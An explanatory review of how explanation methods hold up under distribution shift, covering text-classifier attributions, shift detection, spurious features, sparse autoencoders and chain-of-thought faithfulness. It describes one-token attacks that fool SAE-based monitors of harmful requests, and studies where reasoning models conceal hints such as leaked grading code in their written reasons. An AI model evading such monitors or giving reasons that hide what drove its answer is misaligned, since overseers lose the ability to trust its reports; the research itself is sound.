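In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that explanations of text classifiers in many cases scored higher for faithfulness on unfamiliar text, although the researchers had expected them to become less faithful.

They trained the language model BERT on one set of reviews, then tested it on new reviews from that set and from two related sets. One group of related sets was SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Yelp (mostly reviews of local businesses). The other was Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, input × gradient, the model's attention weights, and "scaled attention", which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. As a baseline, they also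 gave every word a random score.

They again measured sufficiency (keeping only the top-scoring words) and comprehensiveness (deleting them). They averaged the results for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and rescaled both measures so that higher is better. For comprehensiveness, they divided the drop in the model's confidence by the drop when the whole text is deleted. If the model is 95% confident given the full text, 80% confident without the top words and 45% confident given an empty text, the score is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30.

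The model trained on Yelp shows why the higher scores were misleading. F1 measures prediction quality by combining missed cases and false alarms into a score of up to 100.

| Test data | F1 | DeepLIFT, comprehensiveness | Random, comprehensiveness | Scaled attention, sufficiency | Random, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| SST (new) | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
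| IMDB (new) | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose as the predictions got worse, but that of random scores rose by exactly as much, so the rise alone doesn't show that the explanations improved. DeepLIFT's lead over random was 0.04 on all three data sets. On SST, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45, while its lead over random shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. On IMDB, its lead grew to 0.16, so correcting for random scores doesn't always make explanations look worse.

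The paper's full results for comprehensiveness cover five attribution methods on each of twelve combinations of training data and new test data. The raw score was higher on the new data in 41 of these 60 comparisons, but the lead over random scores grew in only 21, shrank in 31 and stayed the same in 8. Measured relative to random scores, faithfulness fell somewhat more often than it rose, which is closer to what Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected.

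Some attribution methods did worse than random scores. When the model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of pantry goods, its F1 fell only from 71.5 to 68.2, but DeepLIFT had a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and plain attention 0.22, both below the 0.27 for random scores. Scaled attention scored 0.51 and beat random scores on every data set. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random scores there, which is easy to test.

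The rescaling may be part of the reason random words score higher on unfamiliar text. Suppose the model's confidence on the new data is only 75% given the full text, but still 45% given an empty text. The same loss of 0.15 now gives a score of 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 instead of 0.30, even though the deleted words had no more effect than before. The length of the texts also changes, and removing half of a one-sentence review is quite different from removing half of a long one.

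The lack of a random baseline probably also explains part of the conflict with the wildlife results. Li and colleagues didn't report how well a random order of pixels would have scored. If it had also scored lower at new locations, some of the fall from 0.778 to 0.584 would reflect a change in how the network responds to blurred photographs, rather than a fault in Grad-CAM. Li and colleagues also tracked the score for the correct class, which a wrong prediction can lower, whereas Chrysostomou and Aletras tracked the score for whichever class the model had predicted. And the wildlife networks performed much worse on their new data than the Yelp model did on its own. The two papers show that raw faithfulness scores can rise or fall under distribution shift, so a tester needs a baseline measured on the same new data.

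Chrysostomou and Aletras also looked at which words the models relied on. For a pantry review that began "Delicious and at a good price", the model trained on pantry reviews relied most on "delicious". The two models trained on music products relied on more general terms, such as "good" and "would recommend". These different explanations may all be accurate, because a model probably won't learn to rely on "delicious" if the word is rare in its training data.

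### When the explanation is part of the model

In some text classifiers, one component selects a few words and a second predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words are the second component's only input, so a faithfulness score is unnecessary. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared one such system, HardKuma, with a similar network that read the full text. On unfamiliar data, the F1 scores of the two systems did not differ significantly in 9 of 12 cases.

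Another system, FRESH, which uses an attribution method to select words and trains a new classifier on them, did less well. With scaled attention selecting a tenth of the words in Yelp reviews, its F1 was 94.0 on Yelp but only 59.3 on SST, where the full-text model scored 86.8. Scaled attention had the highest sufficiency of all the methods on SST, but the words that preserved the original model's confidence were evidently not enough for a second classifier to predict labels accurately.

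Across all the data sets, Chrysostomou and Aletras found few significant correlations between an attribution method's faithfulness scores and how well FRESH performed with it. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because each correlation was based on only a handful of attribution methods, and with so few points only a nearly perfect correlation can be significant.

### Watching for a change in the explanations

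A model's operator often has to wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was correct. A bank, for instance, doesn't yet know which of this month's borrowers will default. Mougan and colleagues therefore proposed comparing explanations of the model's predictions for old and new cases.

In one experiment, they trained a model on Californian records from 2014 to predict whether somebody earned over $50,000, then applied it to records from 2018. To use their explanation shift detector, the operator computes Shapley values for the new records and for records from the original population that the model didn't train on. She then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets apart from the Shapley values alone, and tests it on explanations it hasn't seen.

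The result is the second classifier's AUROC, which is near 0.5 if it can't tell the two sets apart. A higher value means the features are contributing differently to the model's outputs on the new data, and the second classifier's weights show which features' contributions have changed most.

Of the seven places tested with 2018 data, California was the closest to the original and Puerto Rico the furthest. Place of birth was the feature that contributed most to Puerto Rico's difference. A data scientist could use this result to decide which records to check first.

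The detector's clearest advantage is that it ignores changes that don't affect the model. Mougan and colleagues generated data with a feature unrelated to the outcome, then shifted that feature by one standard deviation. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the Shapley values and the predictions stayed the same, so monitoring only the inputs would have caused a false alarm.

They also tested a change that can't be detected by looking at each feature separately. Two features were independent in the training data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, but each kept the same range and average. With 50,000 records, separate tests on the two features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60). The same test on their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷, because the model had learned to predict the product of the two features and its outputs depended on how they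 varied together.

Simpler methods sometimes did nearly as well, however. When Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two features step by step, the detector's signal had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the shift. Comparing only the distributions of the predictions gave 0.97. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones reached just 0.18, but the comparison was unfair. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and so can't detect that two features have started to rise and fall together. The Shapley values had an advantage because the model had already combined the features. A more flexible classifier might have found the change in the raw inputs.

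In another experiment, they trained a model only on White people's records and gradually added people from an ethnic group absent from its training data. The model's features did not include ethnicity. The detector's signal correlated at 0.98 with the new group's share of the data, compared with 0.99 for a standard test on the inputs. They say their method detects such shifts better than the best alternative, but they also describe the difference from this test as statistically insignificant.

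These correlations measure how steadily a signal grows with the shift, but not how soon it would set off an alarm or how often it would give a false one. When Mougan and colleagues varied the type of model and detector for a similar new-group shift, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63. Such values may be enough to show that thousands of new records differ from the old ones, but we can infer very little from them about any single person.

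The detector can't detect concept shift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer. Suppose a recession makes people with high incomes much more likely to default, but the same kinds of people keep applying for loans. The model's inputs, predictions and Shapley values will all look normal, even though it makes many more errors. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method also can't predict how much performance will fall under other shifts.

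An alarm can also sound when the model is still exactly right, as it would in their example of two features whose ranges swap places. A sensible response to an alarm would be to obtain correct answers for a sample of the new cases. Until then, the operator knows only that the data have changed in a way that affects the model's calculations.

### Finding a spurious feature before it causes trouble

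Explanations would be more useful if they exposed a network's weaknesses before the data change. A network that recognises a disease by a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray may do very well at that hospital and fail at another. If an explanation highlighted the tag, the developer could fix the network before anyone else used it. In a 2016 demonstration, LIME showed that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

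The researchers in such demonstrations usually know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help somebody who didn't. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class in training sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For hand X-rays, the network had to estimate the child's stage of development, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

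To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these then switched to the class associated with the feature, they called the network "spurious". If fewer than 10% switched, whatever the class or feature, they called it "normal". This gave them independent knowledge of what the network was using, which most tests of explanations lack.

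They compared heat maps by SSIM, where a score of 1 means the maps are identical. Their rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The numbers in the table are for hand X-rays, and the "ideal map" highlights only the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

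| Method | Spurious network, tagged image: similarity to ideal map | Normal network, tagged image: similarity to ideal map | Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the tag was present and the network relied on it, the maps resembled the ideal map fairly well. But the normal network's maps also resembled the ideal map, although that network did not use the tag. With dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the spurious network's (0.71). A developer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on it.

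The last column represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to inspect X-rays without one. If the two networks' maps look alike, she will have no reason to be suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test. Their conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, which had a similarity of 0.75. But the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so those maps did differ. The difference might come from the tag, or it might be no larger than the difference between two normal networks trained from different initial weights. Even if the tag caused it, a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag, so the developer would still have to guess what was wrong.

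The blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew to look for it. A heat map can show that the background matters, but not that the blur is the reason.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. Some had been warned about possible spurious features. One of the explanation methods was TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious classifier.

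| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the classifier. Unwarned participants who saw explanations were less enthusiastic than those who saw none, but their rating of 3 was neutral, and participants shown influential training images gave a normal classifier the same rating. TCAV's success also depended on the warning because somebody has to name a concept before the method can test for it.

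### Traces that people can't see

Perhaps the heat maps contained the evidence and people failed to notice it. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human observer with a trained classifier. They used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes and three spurious features (a small square, a stripe and random noise). For each feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then sorted explanations from the remaining 60 by kind. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

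Training many networks also solved the problem in the earlier comparison. Any difference due only to initial weights would vary from network to network, so it couldn't help the classifier on new networks.

For integrated-gradients heat maps of 3dshapes images, the classifier's accuracy was 98.7% to 100%. It was still at least 98.4% for images that lacked the spurious feature and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heat maps that a person might have used. For the flatter, simpler dSprites images, accuracy was 72% to 83% overall and only 59% to 69% for unrelated images without the feature. The amount of hidden evidence therefore varies greatly between data sets.

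Their paper also criticises the use of SSIM to compare heat maps. When they replaced the maps with noise, the similarity between spurious and normal networks was 0.996, which looks like a strong result but contains no information. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the score probably depends on how the maps are scaled. The classifier's 51% accuracy on the noise maps, by contrast, is easy to recognise as a failure.

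According to the paper's title, explanations may help to detect "unknown" spurious correlations, but the classifier was trained on 70 networks that its designers had deliberately trained to rely on the spurious feature. A hospital could build a similar detector for its own tag only if it already suspected the tag. In that case, it could simply paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which requires no explanations.

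## Do explanations of a language model's internal features hold up?

Most of the explanations discussed so far score a model's inputs. Researchers who study large language models often want to translate the model's internal numbers into features that a person can name, such as "mentions of living rooms". Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns its features from a sample of text, so it may describe the model badly on other text, just as a surrogate fitted to one group of people may describe a model badly for other groups.

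### How a sparse autoencoder finds and names features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation has 768 numbers, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. An SAE rewrites the activation h as a much longer list of features, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

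z = φ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. W_enc and b_enc give every feature a score, and φ sets most of the scores to zero. One common choice of φ, called Top-K, keeps only the K highest scores. The second equation is the decoder. W_dec, also called the dictionary, holds one direction for each feature. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt activation ĥ stays close to h while few features are active.

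Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each feature by how far the activation extends in its direction, and keeps only the highest score. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so only the third feature is active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

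Keeping only the highest scores creates the same kind of corner as the function max(x1, x2) did for gradients. At (1.02, 3.00), the third feature scores 3.012 and the second scores 3.000, so the explanation is the third feature. Moving the activation by only 0.04, to (0.98, 3.00), lowers the third feature's score to 2.988 and makes the second feature the explanation instead. A working SAE keeps many features, so a small change would mostly swap the ones near the cut-off.

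Features start without labels, so researchers collect texts that strongly activate each one and ask another language model to describe what the texts have in common. These labels can be wrong even on familiar text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian items almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

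### Replacing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much an attacker could change which features are active by replacing or adding a single token. They used Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 with ready-made SAEs. The texts were harmful requests, business headlines, positive film reviews and sentences about the arts. They added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features from the last activation.

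The attack uses gradients to list promising tokens, tries a random batch of them, keeps the one that best serves the attacker's goal, and repeats. Li, Srinivas and colleagues ran it separately at every position in a text and averaged the results, so an attacker who could choose the best position would do better than that average.

After the attack, only about 20% to 30% of a text's original top features remained. This is about as few as the original shared with the unrelated text it was paired with for comparison, where the overlap was less than 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma models).

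The attacker could also aim for a particular explanation. Replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request for a tutorial on insider trading raised the request's overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7% to 57.9%. Attacks on a single active feature switched it off about 90% of the time. In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurls a radio, changing an early "was" to "intelligence" switched off a feature that had been active on the word "radio". Such attacks are a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by watching for a feature that signals harmful requests.

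The attack consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active to begin with, probably because many SAE features never activate.

Some of the changes to the explanations may be correct, though. One attack turned the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", and the overlap fell to 23.8%. UITableView is a term from iPhone programming, so a faithful explanation probably should mention software. Li, Srinivas and colleagues assume that the number of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the change in meaning. But changing one token in a film review from "good" to "bad" reverses its meaning, and the attack allows such changes.

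### What did the attack do to the model?

To check whether the model itself had stayed stable, Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict one property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful. They ran each probe on 600 attacked texts. The share of cases it missed was at most 4.5 percentage points higher than on the original texts, and it was no higher in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and data set.

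This is good evidence that the broad topic was still present in the activations, but much weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that the attacks work "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it detects movement in only one direction. For example, a probe that tests whether the first of two numbers is positive gives the same output for (3, 4) and (3, −40). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and nearly all of them could change without affecting the probe's output.

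The figures also cover only harmful texts that a probe missed. A probe that labeled every text harmful would miss none, so we would also need to know how often a probe flags harmless texts.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues chose every token to change the SAE's features, not the probe's answer, so their results don't show that probes are harder to fool than SAEs. An attack on the probe under the same limits might have worked just as well.

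A more direct test would measure how far the activation moved, compared with how far it moves when a synonym replaces a word. Another would train the topic probe on the SAE's features instead of the raw activations. If that probe could still detect the topic, the explanation would have lost its details but kept the main point. Li, Srinivas and colleagues did read the models' summaries of the original and altered texts. The summaries sometimes differed but rarely reflected the odd token.

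Results from ordinary synonyms are easier to interpret, because synonyms are supposed to preserve the meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66.2% to 73.4% of the top features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. None of the features the researchers had selected for individual testing switched on or off.

Those selected features included each text's most active ones, so the turnover of about 30% must have been lower down the list. This fits the small example above, in which features near the cut-off swap places easily. Someone who reads only the few strongest features would see little change when a word is replaced with a synonym, but a program that compares whole lists of features would record a large one.

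### A dictionary fitted to other text

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a geometric account of what goes wrong with SAEs and transcoders when the text changes naturally. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a dictionary and a few active features, but it reads the input to one of the model's processing blocks and predicts that block's output.

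Activations don't spread evenly in all directions. On any body of text, they extend furthest in a limited set of directions, which Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. They find it from the second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of numbers in the activation. The dictionary also has a set of dominant directions. If Π_new projects an activation onto the subspace active on the new text and Π_dec projects it onto the dictionary's dominant subspace, the faithfulness gap is

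Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries.

When the new activations and the dictionary are each represented by one direction, the gap is √2 times the sine of the angle between the two directions. If the new activations all point 30 degrees away from the dictionary's direction, the gap is √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71, and projecting an activation onto the dictionary's direction loses 25% of its squared length.

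Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. First, the distance between the subspace active on the training text and the new active subspace is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the second-moment matrix. This multiple is large when the weakest direction included in the subspace is barely stronger than the strongest one left out. Second, the activation lost in projection, beyond what any subspace of that size would lose, lies between two multiples of the squared distance, so doubling the distance can quadruple this extra loss. In the 30-degree example, the distance is 0.71 and the loss is 0.25, which is half the squared distance.

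They measured the gap, which can't exceed 11.31, for 64 directions on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The new data were web text from after each model's training, company financial filings, and prompts from HaluEval, a collection designed to make models invent facts.

| Explainer | Model | Training text | Newer web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
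| Transcoder | GPT-2 | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Transcoder | Pythia | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| SAE | GPT-2 | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| SAE | Pythia | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The theory fits the transcoders fairly well, since their gap grows a lot on filings and HaluEval. It explains much less about the SAEs, whose gap was already close to the maximum on their own training text. Two random sets of 64 directions would have a gap of about 10.8 in GPT-2 and 11.1 in Pythia, so the SAEs' dominant directions were about as badly aligned as random ones on the filings and HaluEval.

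Despite this gap, the GPT-2 SAE rebuilt activations well. When Lim and colleagues substituted its reconstructions for the real activations on financial filings, the model's prediction loss (cross-entropy) changed by only 0.0089. The dictionary has 24,576 directions for an activation of 768 numbers, so it can represent plenty that lies outside its 64 strongest directions. The gap measures what a dictionary emphasizes rather than everything it can represent.

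### Realigning the dictionary

Their remedy changes only the decoder, so each text still activates the same features at the same strengths. The first step estimates the new active subspace from about 2,000 unlabelled prompts and rotates the dictionary into it, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least. The second step refits the feature directions so that the existing feature strengths rebuild the new activations more accurately. Penalties keep the refitted dictionary close to the new subspace and to the rotated version. One adaptation takes less than three seconds on these two models, not counting the search for good settings.

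Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They removed the 32 most important features and divided the fall in the model's score for the target token by the size of the change when they removed every feature. The table gives the results for transcoders. The last column shows the best result from five alternatives, which include retraining the transcoder on the new text.

| Model | Text | Unadapted | Realigned | Best alternative |
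|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Familiar | 1.011 | 1.109 | – |
| GPT-2 | Newer web text | 1.017 | 1.494 | 1.476 |
| GPT-2 | Financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 | 1.542 |
| GPT-2 | HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.921 |
| Pythia | Familiar | 0.746 | 0.820 | – |
| Pythia | Newer web text | 1.091 | 1.354 | 1.315 |
| Pythia | Financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 | 1.297 |
| Pythia | HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.693 | 1.530 |

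Realignment gave the highest score in every case, but this doesn't show that the shift had done any damage, because the paper's main results compare adapted and unadapted dictionaries on shifted text. The effect of the shift is the difference between the unadapted transcoder's scores on familiar and shifted text, which are in an appendix. Of the six scores on shifted text, only GPT-2's on HaluEval is lower than the score on familiar text, and all three of Pythia's are higher.

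As with the text classifiers, these raw scores need a random baseline, such as the effect of removing 32 randomly chosen active features on each data set. Without one, they can't show whether the unadapted explanations got better or worse.

A higher score may also not always be better. Suppose the target token's score is 10 with all the features, 6 with none, and 5 without the top 32. The result is (10 − 5)/(10 − 6) = 1.25, which is above 1 because the features left after removing the top 32 lower the target token's score. A result of 1.69 shows that the top features have a strong effect, but a dictionary could reach it by exaggerating those features.

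An experiment on GPT-2's HaluEval transcoder separates the two steps:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely reduced measured faithfulness by 40%. The unchanged encoder had learned to work with the old directions, so rotating the dictionary alone probably left the feature strengths mismatched with the directions they multiply. The rotation did help as a starting point for the refit, which raised the score from 0.85 to 0.96. But the gap is a poor measure to monitor on its own, because it can fall to zero while faithfulness drops sharply, and the name "faithfulness gap" overstates what it measures.

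The method also varied between cases. For four of the six combinations of model and new text, the SAE results used only the rotation, the step that did so badly here. Lim and colleagues chose such settings on separate prompts from the same source, partly using the removal score itself. That is a legitimate way to tune a method, but the comparison is fair only if they tuned the alternatives similarly.

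Nobody optimised the HaluEval prompts against the model or its explainer, although the paper calls the shift "adversarial". Realignment's success on them is therefore no evidence that it would resist the one-token attacks.

On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, realigning a public SAE raised the removal score on HaluEval only from 0.7892 to 0.7936, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.7913. The experiments used a single random seed, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The practical advantage of realignment is speed, since it took about 30 seconds and fine-tuning took nearly five and a half hours.

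One example in the paper shows a larger change than the average case. For a prompt where the next word was "American", three GPT-2 features pushed the model away from nationality words under the old dictionary (−0.55) and towards them under the realigned one (+1.39). But Lim and colleagues picked those three features for their effect under the realigned dictionary. When they picked nationality features with the old dictionary and tested them on new prompts, the average push rose only from 1.31 to 1.39.

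### Plain probes on unfamiliar prompts

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested one sparse autoencoder (SAE) before and after a distribution shift. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2. Some of the training prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. The unfamiliar test set came from other sources and used other jailbreaks.

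They trained one probe on the model's own activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. The second probe scored 0.0018 lower than the first on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. The second gap is about 27 times the first, though still under five percentage points if these are AUROC figures, like the post's other results. The probe on the model's own activations provides a control, which the removal scores lack. It scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, so the activations contained the information and the SAE lost some of it. Training the SAE further on chat data cut the gap on unfamiliar prompts from 0.048 to 0.039.

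Smith and colleagues found that probes built on five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well than a plain probe. They had expected the SAE probes to transfer better, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result on eight data sets that they or others had deliberately shifted, for instance by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression. The shift does not explain all of this deficit, since across their 113 data sets the SAE probes beat the plain methods only 2.2% of the time under ordinary conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called these results "substantially more negative" than those in their own earlier post.

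They also traced one failure to its cause. The task was to detect whether a prompt contained the phrase "living room". A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The label should have been "mentions of living rooms in English", but nobody could have learned that from English examples alone.

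Realigning the dictionary wouldn't repair this feature, because the method of Lim and colleagues leaves the encoder unchanged. A feature that doesn't respond to French still won't respond to it, whatever its decoder direction.

### Are probes a fair test of the explanations?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion in a comment on the DeepMind post. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce probes that generalise better than plain ones. The experiments test whether a classifier transfers better when it depends on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about, and that such a clear gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team also wrote in the post that they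 had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better.

Marks is right about the overall scores, because a plain probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect, while an SAE learns its features without information about the task. His objection doesn't apply to the living-room feature, where the problem is what one feature responds to and how people describe it. It also doesn't explain the information lost in reconstruction.

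He would accept a test in which people read the labels and decide which features a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test with OpenAI's o1 in place of the people. For each of three tasks, o1 ranked eight features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, and they concluded that the third task needed all eight. Because the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, they concluded that irrelevant features were not the main problem.

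Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether SAEs find the right features even without a distribution shift. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built artificial data from known features and checked how many an SAE recovered. In the conference version of the paper, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to split into features than artificial ones. But if the result carries over to real models, an SAE feature could keep its meaning under every synonym and change of text without being one the model uses.

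Unreliable features can still be useful when a person can check what they suggest. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They found that all the questions in the data were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running their comparison, and the corrections helped the plain probes too.

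Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a data set of human and AI-written text, where a feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have found this without an SAE, because their plain classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

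## Do the reasons a language model writes out stay accurate when its prompt is changed?

When a user asks a language model to think step by step, it writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that ends in an answer. Companies also train "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before they reply. Many people read the chain of thought as the model's explanation of its answer.

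The typical failure is that a change to the prompt changes the answer, but the model's written reasons leave out the effect of that change. An attack on a saliency map instead keeps the label and changes the explanation. In the four-outcome table, the language model's failure usually belongs in the row where both the answer and the explanation change, because the new reasons support the new answer, though they don't accurately describe how the model reached it. Unlike a gradient, which is calculated from the network by a fixed formula, written reasons are more output from the same model, and nothing forces them to match the computation that picked the answer.

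### When the right answer always comes first

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, for instance by putting the answer in the same position in every worked example or by attributing an answer to an authority. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned the biases.

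Suppose a prompt gives a model ten solved exam questions, then asks which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars: (A) nitrogen, (B) oxygen, (C) carbon dioxide or (D) argon. When the correct letter varies across the solved questions, the model answers (C), which is right. When the correct letter is always (A), the model answers (A) and writes that Mars, like Earth, has an atmosphere of mostly nitrogen. A reader would conclude that the model has a fact wrong about Mars. To check, a tester can swap nitrogen and argon. If the model still answers (A), and now writes that argon is heavy enough for Mars's weak gravity to hold, then the option's position determined the answer and the model wrote an explanation to fit it.

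If the answers to 25 of 100 such questions switch to (A), and 2 of those 25 chains of thought mention the pattern, the disclosure rate is 8%. But models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. If repeating the unbiased prompt also switches 3 answers to (A), about 3 of the 25 switches probably had nothing to do with the pattern.

### Six kinds of hint

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. Each question appeared once on its own and once with a hint pointing to an option the model had not chosen. There were six hints:

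- the user's own opinion
- a scripted earlier answer from the model
- a black square beside the right option in ten solved examples
- an answer in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message about unauthorised access to the answer

When a model switched its answer to the hinted option, it counted as disclosing the hint if its chain of thought both mentioned the hint and relied on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't indicate that an explanation is complete.

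Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and more explicit hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives disclosure rates under two methods of judging the same text. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for keywords such as "professor", and a panel of models judged only the cases without a match.

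| Hint | Answers that switched | Disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

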